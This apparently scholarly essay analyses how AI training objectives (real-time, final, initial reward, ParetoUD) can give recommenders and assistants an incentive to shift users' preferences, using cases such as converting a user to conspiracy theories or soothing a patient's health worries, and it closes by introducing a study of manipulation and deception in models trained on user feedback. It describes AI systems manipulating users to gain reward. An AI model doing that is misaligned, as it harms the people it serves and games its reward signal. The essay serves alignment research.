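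A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. The two-post feed is therefore ambiguous. To get a single best policy, designers have to choose a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is the whole record of states, cognitive states and actions. This choice determines whose evaluations count, and therefore which kinds of influence increase U.

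### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob rates being shown this material at −100, and the believing Bob rates it at 100. The values for doing nothing can be taken from a companion example about a personal trainer, which the paper describes as mathematically identical. In that example, doing nothing is worth 10 in the first cognitive state and −100 in the second.

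Suppose we score each step according to Bob's cognitive state at that step. The first push scores −100 and each later push scores 100, so H pushes total 100(H − 2), while H steps of inaction total 10H.

| Steps | Always push | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Pushing is the better policy at every horizon longer than two steps. If inaction were worth 0 to the natural Bob, the two policies would tie at two steps, and pushing would still be better from three steps on. One table in the paper's appendix lists pushing as optimal at every horizon, which conflicts with the main text and with this arithmetic.

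The totals are different if a single version of Bob evaluates every step. Under the natural Bob's reward function, ten pushes total −1,000 and ten steps of inaction total 100. Under the believer's, the pushes total 1,000 and inaction totals −1,000.

A defender of the running total might answer that if conversion were so bad, the natural Bob should have rated the first push far below −100, and lower still for longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues compare adjusting ratings in this way to strategic voting. If the natural Bob may adjust his ratings to outweigh the believer's, the believer may adjust his in return, and so on without end. The running total also assumes that the two Bobs measure rewards on a common scale.

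Another example in the same paper shows how much that assumption matters. In one cognitive state, inaction is worth 5 and influence 0. In the other, which influence brings about, inaction is worth 25 and influence 20. Both reward functions rank inaction higher, so the setting has no normative ambiguity. Over three steps, however, inaction earns only 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximizing total reward therefore selects a policy that both reward functions reject. On the paper's view, the system should follow the ranking the two functions share. Someone who took the numbers at face value could reply that the person ends up in a state where both actions feel better.

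### Influence measured against doing nothing

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy π_noop, under which the system always takes an action that does nothing. The way the person's cognitive state would develop under this policy is the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it produces any other distribution over the sequence of cognitive states:

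P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person, so there is no incentive if even one optimal policy lets the person's reward function change as it naturally would. Keeping people as they are counts as influence if they would otherwise have changed.

This definition covers more than the instrumental control incentive, because it includes side effects. The earlier feed, which scores posts as if the user's state were unshifted and whose user already clicks on provocative posts with probability 0.6, has no control incentive on that state. But every optimal policy shifts the user, so the feed has an incentive for influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense. They chose the broader definition because they doubt that accidental changes are generally harmless, and they cite Farquhar and colleagues'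 news-site simulation, in which readers' interests kept drifting after the incentive was removed.

### Which objectives current methods resemble

Ordinary training adds up rewards without naming the cognitive state that supplies them. Carroll and colleagues fill in the missing θ for several methods.

Using reinforcement learning to train a recommender on clicks or viewing time resembles maximizing real-time reward. That objective scores each step by the person's reward function at that step, R_{θ_t}, which makes converting Bob optimal. Reward learning, as interpreted in the example of Charlie's therapy chatbot, resembles maximizing initial reward, which scores every step by the person's starting reward function, R_{θ_0}.

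Standard RLHF resembles final reward, which evaluates every step by the person's last cognitive state. A rater reads a whole response before evaluating it. If we treat each token, or fragment of text, as one step, the rating reflects any change of mind the response has caused. Final reward leaves more room for influence than real-time reward does, because it ignores any objections the person had at earlier steps. Even with a horizon of one, it favours converting Bob, because it scores the push by his views after he has become a believer.

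These matches are interpretations, and the authors call them informal. If we treat a whole reply as one step, the same RLHF procedure also matches a myopic objective, and they list it under both headings. Raters often judge conversations they did not take part in, so training would reward influence on the rater, which may not carry over to users.

The matches rest on three further assumptions: the system's observations reveal the person's cognitive state, different people's minds change in the same way, and training covers the range of people the system will meet. If these fail, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people in many conditions and may not correspond to anyone's actual state of mind. The paper predicts, but does not prove, that such a mixture would also permit undesirable influence.

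In a workshop abstract of the same work, Carroll and colleagues wrote that agents trained with current techniques "will systematically attempt to shift our future preferences". In the conference version, they claim only that current methods may reward such influence, which is the most these approximate matches can support.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

Earlier researchers disagreed about how far ahead a system should plan. Krueger and colleagues favoured myopia, while Everitt, Farquhar and their colleagues gave examples in which a system influences people even with a horizon of one. A 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon could remove some influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

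The horizon limits what a system can learn to do. If changing someone's mind takes twenty conversations, a system trained over a horizon of ten can't learn to do it.

It also determines whether the gains from influence outweigh the losses, as the threshold of three steps in Bob's case shows. The paper proves a more general result, Theorem 1, for a class of DR-MDPs that it calls 2-reward. These have finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions, and two possible reward functions for the person. The person starts with one reward function, changes to the other only if the system takes a particular influence action in a reachable state, and can never change back.

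Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. Theorem 1 requires a policy whose average after the change exceeds, by more than some positive ε, the best average that the system could earn without ever causing the change:

r̄(after the change) − r̄(best without it) > ε

Real-time reward then creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. In the proof, the system loses reward once to get the person to change, then gains reward at every step. The loss may be large, but it stays fixed while the total gain grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

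The two-post feed meets the conditions if we count expected clicks as rewards. A shifted user yields 0.9 clicks per round and an unshifted one at most 0.5, so the conditions hold for any ε below 0.4. The theorem does not apply to Bob because he recovers when the system stops, although the arithmetic is similar. It also covers welcome changes, such as the user's new interest in statistics lessons.

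The third effect works in the opposite direction. Some influence raises reward at first but lowers it later, and only a system with a long horizon takes the later loss into account. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets more engagement today but leaves users disillusioned. With invented numbers, suppose a trusting user values news at 3 and clickbait at 4, but a disillusioned user values news at only 1 and clickbait at 0. A myopic system shows clickbait to a trusting user. Over two rounds, clickbait followed by news gives a total of 5, news twice gives 6, and news followed by clickbait gives 7, so a system with a horizon of two saves the clickbait for the second round. If it replans before every round, always looking two rounds ahead, it keeps postponing the clickbait and shows only news. According to the paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait and tested the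 idea successfully.

However, lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait could make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes longer to achieve and longer to yield a reward. Even a single kind of influence can become optimal and then stop being optimal as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructions, inaction earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 per step for the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. In another construction, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though the paper describes such cases as contrived.

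Engineers may also misjudge their system's horizon. One example is a recommender that picks whichever item has the highest predicted viewing time for the rest of the session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one item at a time, but its engineers repeatedly deploy it and retrain the predictor on the new data. This amounts to policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs, so with accurate predictions the recommender converges to the best long-horizon policy.

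The two-post feed learns to open with a provocative post after two retrainings. Suppose it starts by showing moderate posts, apart from a few random ones that supply data, and its predictor estimates total clicks over both rounds. At first, a provocative opening post leads to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 clicks, because a moderate post usually follows it. The first retrained feed therefore still opens with a moderate post, but it has learned to show provocative posts to users who have already shifted. A provocative opening now leads to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 clicks, so after the next retraining the feed shows it to everyone. On a real platform, poor predictions, changing users and filters that add variety would interfere with this process, and the authors note that nobody has studied by how much.

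### Reward lock-in and the reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues find two problems with judging everything by people's original preferences, an apparent solution when real-time reward gives a system an incentive to change people.

They call the first one "reward lock-in." If designers learn Bob's reward function when he is already a believer, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers by chance, the policy is to convert him again, whatever he now wants. Relearning his preferences regularly may not help, because he will ask for more of the same if he is still a believer.

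A robot can also cause lock-in by blocking what the human does. In one example, a robot and a human play a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, and the human comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A finished dish scores 25 points and takes three onions and one plate. The human gets an extra point for each delivery of the kind they enjoy, so a dish is worth 28 to a human who enjoys only onions and 26 to one who enjoys only plates. If the human starts out enjoying only plates, a robot that maximizes real-time reward blocks the plates until the human switches to onions. A robot that maximizes initial reward blocks the onions, even when delivering one would raise the score, because delivering a single onion could lead the human to enjoy onions.

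The second fault is that initial reward can drive people away from the preferences that it serves. The paper adapts a case from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet. Initial reward counts only his original ambition, so under this objective the assistant should make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, even though he would then rate each step at −10. The objective would recommend the same if the figure were −10,000, because it ignores the reward function he has once he is a poet.

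Removing a control incentive would not prevent Derek's change of mind, because the assistant gets its reward from the poetry and the change is only a side effect.

### Eight objectives compared

The paper sets out eight objectives. In the table, r_θ(t) is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), the value of step t under cognitive state θ, and P_noop is the probability under the inaction policy.

| Objective | What the system maximizes | Motive | Failure |
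|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t r_{θ_t}(t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Changing the judge can pay |
| Final reward | Σ_t r_{θ_H}(t) | People judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σ_t r_{θ_0}(t) | Ignoring later changes should remove the reason to cause them | Lock-in, and misery for a changed person |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) r_θ(t) | People should be free to develop as they would without the system | No credit for improving on that development, and some influence remains |
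| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t r_{θ_t}(t), using only policies that preserve the natural reward evolution | With influence ruled out, real-time reward is safe | Often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | r_{θ_t}(t) for the current step | A system blind to the future cannot plan to change it | Immediate influence remains, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ_t r_{θ*}(t) for a chosen θ* | One cognitive state may be the right judge | Someone must choose it, and influence away from it can pay |
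| ParetoUD | No single sum; two conditions on policies | Every version of the person should gain from the system | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty resembles natural shifts reward, as do Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives when they use a natural baseline. The next table gives the best policy under each objective in three of the examples. Bob, Derek and the clickbait user all start in their original cognitive states. Under real-time reward, the best policy converts Bob only if the horizon is above two. The clickbait column assumes a short horizon.

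| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | convert | leave alone | news, then clickbait at the end |
| Final | convert | push until the last step | news |
| Initial | leave alone | push | clickbait |
| Natural shifts | leave alone | push | clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | leave alone | leave alone | news |
| Myopic | leave alone | push | clickbait |
| Privileged | depends on θ* | depends on θ* | depends on θ* |
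| ParetoUD | leave alone | leave alone | news |

An assistant that maximizes natural shifts reward pushes Derek because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet without it, and this objective evaluates outcomes by that ambition. Under final reward, the assistant stops pushing just before the end, probably because doing nothing restores Derek's old ambition, by which his time as a poet scores well. If so, the system has chosen the reward function used to evaluate it.

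Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the bad outcome in all three columns, and both do so by recommending inaction every time. The authors count showing news as inaction for the clickbait recommender.

### Changes that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD is the authors' attempt to allow some influence without deciding which kinds are legitimate. Its first condition is unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when cognitive state θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

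EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

so that no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing. The condition resembles one in game theory, under which nobody should be worse off for joining an agreement. Inaction always meets it. The second condition, Pareto efficiency, therefore rules out a policy if another unambiguously desirable one is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. Neither condition compares the size of one version's gain with another's loss, so the two Bobs do not need a common scale.

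Taylor, another character in the paper, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so the setting is normatively ambiguous. The current Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the assistant encourage either career, but gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

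No such agreement is possible in Bob's case. The natural Bob rates any push far below inaction, so only inaction qualifies. The paper describes this caution as the method's main weakness. It suggests asking whether anyone should build the system at all when no action suits every version of the person.

The method can also recommend influence that few people would welcome. In an example about dehydration, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so the assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough to aim for three. ParetoUD recommends making him anxious, although the anxious Charlie is unhappy about missing his new target. The paper marks this result as hard to assess.

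Counting every cognitive state the person could reach causes a different problem, which a variation on the two-post feed illustrates. Suppose the feed can also show a documentary, which changes nobody's cognitive state. The unshifted user clicks it with probability 0.65 and a shifted user with probability 0.2. Showing moderate posts counts as inaction.

| Posts shown | Judged by the unshifted user | Judged by the shifted user | Unambiguously desirable? |
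|---|---|---|---|
| two moderate | 1.00 | 0.60 | yes (inaction) |
| two documentaries | 1.30 | 0.40 | no |
| documentary and moderate | 1.15 | 0.50 | no |
| documentary and provocative | 1.05 | 1.10 | yes |
| two provocative | 0.80 | 1.80 | no |

Showing two documentaries would suit the user's initial preferences and leave them unchanged. ParetoUD rejects this plan because the shifted user would dislike it, even though the user shifts only if the feed shows a provocative post. It selects one documentary and one provocative post instead, because both the initial and the shifted user prefer that to inaction. The user therefore ends up shifted by a post that was included to satisfy preferences the post itself creates.

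These results all depend on what counts as inaction, which designers have to define. In the clickbait example, the recommender's default is to show news, a choice the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, ParetoUD would require the recommender to show clickbait, because the trusting user's reward function rates it above news at every step.

### Adding the cognitive state to the ordinary state

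An ordinary MDP could represent all of this if designers made θ part of the state. The reward function would then be R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), one fixed rule covering every condition of the person. Carroll and colleagues agree that this is possible, but point out that designers would still have to decide which evaluation counts when θ and θ′ disagree about a step. The usual reading is that θ, the condition before the action, gives the score, which is the same as real-time reward. If the designers do not specify which one counts, they have not yet chosen an objective.

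The DR-MDP paper itself proves that an MDP is expressive enough. For any utility function U(ξ), it constructs an MDP whose state records the entire history and whose reward is zero until the last step, when it is U(ξ). This MDP has the same optimal policies as the original problem, so any behaviour that is optimal in a DR-MDP is also optimal in some MDP.

It adds a notation for how a person's earlier or later self would judge what happens to them now. For example, it can record that the natural Bob objects to conspiracy theories even at a time when Bob would enjoy them, which a table of his reactions as they happen would leave out. This is a modest contribution, because it makes designers state a choice they would otherwise make by default but does not help them choose well.

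### Assumptions and later work

Carroll and colleagues compare the objectives on the assumption that designers know every reward function a person could have and how the person moves between them. In practice, designers would have to learn both. Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure that groups people by cognitive state, learns a reward function for each group, and estimates the transitions from records of how people changed. This procedure requires designers to observe cognitive states, while the 2022 method for recommenders had to infer preferences from choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because the objectives fail even under these favourable conditions.

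They also assume that doing nothing is a meaningful option, so they require choosing a default, as path-specific objectives do. For a social media feed, researchers have used posts in reverse chronological order, random posts and no platform at all as the default. The examples are tiny and the authors chose their numbers. They are enough to prove that each objective can go wrong, but they can't show how often a real assistant would face cases like Bob's or Derek's.

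The formalism gives people no direct way to evaluate a change in themselves either. A reward function rates what happens in the world, so Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories but not directly to becoming someone who believes them. The authors suggest letting reward functions rate transitions between cognitive states, but leave this to later work.

Some recent papers question whether a single label θ can represent what changes in a person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction, so a passing wish may conflict with a long-term commitment. A DR-MDP could give each combination of preferences its own θ, but θ would not show which preference was the commitment. The paper also argues that a system judged only on satisfying expressed preferences could succeed by shaping them. This is a more general form of the problem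 with real-time reward.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines what happens when people's feedback on moral questions changes between sessions. Two groups of participants came to use fewer features of the cases in later sessions. They might have stopped weighing all the information, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. The paper concludes that alignment requires understanding the mechanism behind such a change. This is a problem for a DR-MDP because the same answers would fit both explanations. A procedure that learned reward functions from them would treat a tired participant and a thoughtful one alike, and the error would carry over into the natural reward evolution.

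Carroll and colleagues expected that others could extend their model from one person to a society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) addresses the question for populations by studying how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the network of social ties and differences between people. It quotes Kanwal and Tran, who argued earlier in 2026 that alignment should be about "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

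It also describes rewards for acting against a user's true preferences as a failure of alignment. Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful that a person has one set of true preferences and argue that designers could not find it even if it existed. Modeling a population instead of one person would not remove the incentive in the single-person model. They point out that a rule for making collective decisions over time might start with actions that everyone dislikes if those actions bring people's later preferences into agreement.

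## Which changes of preference count as legitimate

ParetoUD does not rank the different versions of a person, but it often recommends inaction when those versions disagree. An assistant that acts in those cases needs a standard for telling acceptable changes in a person from unacceptable ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers may be unable to derive such a standard from a formal model, because the same model can describe both manipulation and welcome growth.

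### One model, two stories

Bob's story is about manipulation, while Diana's is about growth. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

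| | Bob | Diana |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | show conspiracy theories | nudge her to exercise |
| Condition this produces | believer | energized |
| If the system does nothing | he returns to his natural state | she goes back to being tired |
| Original self's rating of inaction and of action | 10 and −100 | 10 and −100 |
| Changed self's rating of inaction and of action | −100 and 100 | −100 and 100 |

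Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but the trainer to nudge Diana, perhaps because her energized self seems closer to who she wants to be. The two cases have identical ratings and transitions, so a general rule that looks only at those must treat them the same way. Maximizing real-time reward converts Bob and nudges Diana, while ParetoUD does neither. Carroll and colleagues still judge the two cases differently in their list of the best policy for each objective, marking converting Bob as undesirable and nudging Diana as hard to assess.

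The argument depends on the two cases calling for different answers, which the paper assumes only for the sake of argument. It acknowledges that nudging Diana may be paternalistic and that she may be right to want some peace. Its claim that every objective fails in at least one of the two cases also applies only to general rules. A designer could write an objective that treats Bob's situation and Diana's differently, and the paper accepts that this is easy for simple examples. For a social media feed, the designer would have to decide in advance, for every hobby, travel interest and political party, whether the feed may steer someone towards it.

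An obvious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on this incompleteness, but they answer that designers could hardly elicit every relevant fact from people, least of all in the form of rewards. The argument therefore shows that ratings and transitions are not enough, but it leaves open whether a richer model would be. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several additions.

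### Earlier, present and future selves

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Suppose the assistant could wean her off junk food, talk her out of worrying about it, or leave her alone. The invented ratings below show how four versions of Alice would judge a year of each policy, with being left alone set to zero.

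| Who judges | Weaning | Soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice when she asked for help | 6 | −8 |
| Alice tonight, wanting fast food | −1 | 2 |
| Alice after weaning | 7 | −8 |
| Alice after soothing | −5 | 9 |

An assistant that follows Alice's earlier preferences weans her off the food, which respects a commitment she made for this situation. But if a doctor later told her that the health problem was gone, the assistant would still refuse to order the food. The rule also depends on an arbitrary starting date. If Alice had installed the assistant tonight, her earliest preferences on record would be tonight's, and the assistant would soothe her instead.

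An assistant that follows Alice's present preferences soothes her, because she wants that tonight. If it keeps updating to whatever she wants at the time, it will rate a soothed Alice as more satisfied than a weaned one, by 9 to 7. In the paper's version, training for future satisfaction also teaches the assistant to soothe her, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. The paper asks whether we should call the assistant aligned if the Alice who asked for help would have been horrified by this outcome.

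Philosophers have studied a similar problem in choices people make for themselves. Cardiff University's *choosing for changing selves i*, a blog post, begins with the decision to take an umbrella, which depends on how likely rain is and how much one values staying dry. Deciding whether to have a child is harder, because becoming a parent may change what one values. One could rely on the values one has when deciding or on those one will have when the effects arrive.

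In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves. Alice's future self depends on the policy, so each policy's future score comes from the Alice it would produce. With equal weights, weaning scores (6 − 1 + 7)/3 = 4 and soothing scores (−8 + 2 + 9)/3 = 1, so the assistant weans her. If the past self's weight is less than about 0.15 and the other two selves share the rest equally, soothing scores higher.

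The assistant could exploit even carefully chosen weights. If it made the soothed Alice happy enough to rate her year at 20, soothing would score 4.67 with equal weights and overtake weaning. A person deciding whether to become a parent doesn't usually have this problem, because nobody is designing their future self to give a high rating. The average also assumes that all the selves rate their lives on a common scale, as the real-time objective did for Bob.

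Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the weights in this approach are hard to choose. Their more basic objection is that dividing a life into time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person. Alice asked for help because she expected to be the same person who would later want fast food. Counting her request as one vote among several misses what she was trying to do.

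### Preferences about preferences

Alice enjoys junk food but wishes she didn't. Ashton and Franklin call this a guilty pleasure, and they call her wish a meta-preference, a preference about another preference. A person can also approve of their own likes and dislikes, or regret disliking exercise. Franklin, Ashton and two colleagues had set out the idea of meta-preferences earlier in 2022, in a call for research on preference change.

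Ashton and Franklin distinguish two related kinds of preference. A conative preference concerns what one will want in the future. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, to avoid missing out on dishes made with them. A preference-change preference concerns how the change happens. For example, Alice might welcome losing her taste for junk food by learning to cook, but not by being frightened.

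Ashton and Franklin's objection to causal methods and natural baselines rests on these distinctions. The 2022 penalty by Carroll and colleagues would count both weaning and soothing as departures from the random-recommendation baseline. A path-specific objective that protects both Alice's appetite and her worries would give the assistant no reason to change either, even though she asked for help with her appetite. Ashton and Franklin warn that denying people the changes they want could trap them in preferences they don't want.

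The objection is strongest against methods that penalize all change. Path-specific objectives let designers choose what to protect, so designers could protect Alice's worries and let the assistant influence her appetite. But they would have to know which change she wanted, and they could not learn this from the causal diagram. Meta-preferences could supply that information.

Meta-preferences also help explain why tonight's request need not count as a change of mind. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now, but it will not change their wish to be healthy. A chronic illness might change that wish. Philosophers call an event that changes people this deeply a transformative experience.

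Soothing Alice, however, changes her meta-preference. It removes her objection to her appetite but not the appetite, so she can indulge it without guilt. The assistant has wronged her if we judge by her original meta-preferences, but not if we judge by her new ones. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences and so make other changes legitimate, but they leave open how easy this would be.

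A second difficulty is that meta-preferences can conflict. Tonight, Alice may wish she didn't like junk food and also wish she could stop feeling bad about liking it. The second wish is about the first. Ashton and Franklin's paper allows any number of such levels but doesn't specify which should prevail.

One proposal is to ask for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also tell users which preferences it has inferred, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether they really like them. This would help when the system has misunderstood the user. Consent would not settle Alice's case, because she might agree tonight to stop worrying, even though she told the assistant to ignore such requests when she asked for help. Asking for consent also requires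 a good forecast of the change.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could rate changes in a person, which would bring meta-preferences into a DR-MDP. Suppose we subtract a one-off penalty c when the natural Bob becomes a believer, and otherwise maximize real-time reward. Over H steps, constant pushing earns 100(H − 2) − c and inaction earns 10H, so the penalty deters the system only if c is greater than 90H − 200. That threshold is 700 for ten steps and 8,800 for a hundred, and for any fixed penalty there is a horizon long enough that the system will push. For Bob's objection to becoming a believer to be decisive, it has to limit which policies the system may choose.

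### Meta-preferences as constraints

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran take this approach in *Constructive Alignment*. Their system maximizes an estimate of a person's well-being, but only among policies that satisfy a set of meta-preferences. The authors choose these themselves and say that other choices are possible. They formalize four as constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the total conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as urges and long-term values, must stay below a limit.
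- **Reflective endorsement:** the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by their preferences at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's expected preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.

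They describe a fifth, keeping people's future options open when their preferences are uncertain, without writing it as a constraint.

Most of these constraints do not distinguish weaning Alice from soothing her. Both policies reduce the conflict between her appetite and her values, so both support inner coherence. Leaving her alone might violate inner coherence, because the formula adds up conflict regardless of who caused it. Alice approves of either policy afterwards, so both pass reflective endorsement. Like the final-reward objective, that constraint uses the person's final preferences, so it has the same weakness.

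Bounded influence limits both policies according to how far they change Alice's preferences. It also compares average preferences, so an assistant that was equally likely to make her much more or much less worried could count as having no influence. Epistemic integrity rules out some ways of soothing her, such as telling her falsely that junk food is harmless, but it would allow the assistant to change the subject whenever she mentioned her health.

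Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measures, the limits and the baseline open, and describe each as a modelling decision that involves a normative commitment. They concede that a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where the person is already on a harmful path. If Alice's eating is compulsive, a strict limit on influence could stop the assistant from giving her the help she asked for.

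### Judging how the change comes about

One alternative is to look at what caused the change instead of comparing the selves before and after it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider people whose preferences change only because they learn something. In that case, an assistant could aim for what a person would want if they were better informed or had thought harder. If Alice worries because she has misread a medical report, correcting her mistake soothes her and also serves her informed preferences.

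They call this a partial solution, because people also change through drift, deliberate choice or a new way of life, and in those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. People can also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. If Alice knows all the risks and comes to care more about enjoying food than about living longer, more information would not show whether her earlier or later preference is right.

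In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of online posts, Nora Ammann proposes judging a change in values by the process that produced it. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She takes the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. In one of her examples, two people come to love jazz, and she wants to be able to call one change problematic and the other acceptable without deciding whether loving jazz is good. Her proposed criterion is how far the person determined the change themselves.

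By this standard, neither weaning nor soothing Alice is acceptable or unacceptable in itself.

| | Alice can follow and refuse the influence | The influence bypasses her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Weaning | The assistant suggests recipes and shows her what she ate last month | It fills her feed with alarming stories until burgers disgust her |
| Soothing | It shows her test results that suggest she worries too much | It flatters her and hides news about her health |

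Under the process view, the changes in the left-hand column are legitimate and those in the right-hand column are not. The assistant can also apply this view to Bob's and Diana's cases. A trainer that reminds Diana of a plan she made herself respects her self-determination, while a feed that floods Bob with conspiracy theories does not respect his. The two systems differ in how they influence the person, which the original model reduced to a single action.

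Self-determination is a matter of degree, however, and often hard to judge. An assistant could show Alice accurate test results but only the reassuring ones. She could question each result without knowing that others were left out. Conversely, medication for depression may change what a patient cares about without any reflection on the patient's part, yet many patients welcome the change. Requiring voluntary consent would cover most such cases, but not those in which the patient could not foresee the effect.

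*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, also argues that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes how a system could do this without persuading anyone. If an assistant satisfies someone's current preferences too well, it may remove the friction that would have led them to reconsider. An assistant that orders Alice's burger quickly and without comment doesn't change her preferences, but it may spare her the discomfort that would have changed them. Comparing her preferences with the natural baseline could reveal this, but checking only whether they have changed would not.

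*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses "legitimate" more narrowly, for changes in people's moral judgements that an AI system should take into account, such as those that reflect well-formed preferences. It pairs legitimate change with reweighting older and newer answers, and random variation with noise-robust training. Designers would still have to decide which kind of change they were looking at. Even if Alice changed her mind after careful thought, the assistant could have caused the change by choosing what she thought about.

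Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with standards for its task and role, and ultimately with an ideal of what a good assistant does, instead of with the individual's preferences. A good dietitian would remind Alice of her goal and ask what had changed, but would not lie to her or take away her lunch. People already hold teachers and doctors, who change others as part of their job, to such standards. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, since people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. However, a dietitian sees a patient for an hour at a time, while an assistant may be present at every meal, so a dietitian's standards may not suit an assistant.

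### What designers can write as an objective

The answers differ in how much of them anyone has turned into mathematics.

| Answer | Formal version | What designers still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Initial reward | A starting date |
| Present preferences | Real-time or myopic reward | A reason to trust preferences the system has changed |
| Weighted selves | Weighted sum of each self's total reward | The weights and a common scale |
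| Informed preferences | Models for special cases, such as people learning their own tastes | A model of what someone would conclude after reflection |
| Meta-preferences | Constraints in outline | Measures, limits and a choice of whose meta-preferences count |
| Legitimate process | Fragments, such as the constraint on factual error | A definition of self-determination that a program can apply |
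| Ideal of a good assistant | No general objective | The standards, and a way to reason about them |

The answers that are easiest to write down deal worst with a system that can change the person. A utility function over whole histories, as in a DR-MDP, could in principle reward a legitimate process, because it can depend on every step. But it would need a record that distinguishes honest reassurance from misleading reassurance, and a rule for scoring them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that logicians have already formalized parts of such reasoning, including which arguments survive objections and which duties follow from others. They see the main task as connecting these logics to probability theory, decision theory and machine learning.

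Other recent proposals rely on safeguards instead of a single objective. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that systems with more power over how preferences form should face stricter requirements of reflective endorsement, disclosure, contestability and reversibility. It also calls for measures of well-being that do not depend on engagement. Gârbacea proposes letting users view, correct and delete the preferences a model has learned about them, and having the model learn their meta-preferences too.

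Disclosure and independent measures would help Alice, because someone could notice that her health was getting worse while her satisfaction rose. A right to reverse the change would help her less, because once the assistant had soothed her, she would no longer want her old worries back. For reversibility to protect her, she would have to arrange a check before her preferences changed, for instance by naming a friend or doctor whom the assistant must consult before it drops her original request.

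## Chat assistants trained on user feedback

Alice and her assistant are invented, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar behaviour in real language models trained on the approval of simulated users. Developers have mostly relied on paid raters for feedback, but ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up under a reply, are free, show whether customers are satisfied, and could help fit an assistant to each person. The experiment tested what a model learns when it is rewarded for such ratings.

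### Four kinds of conversation

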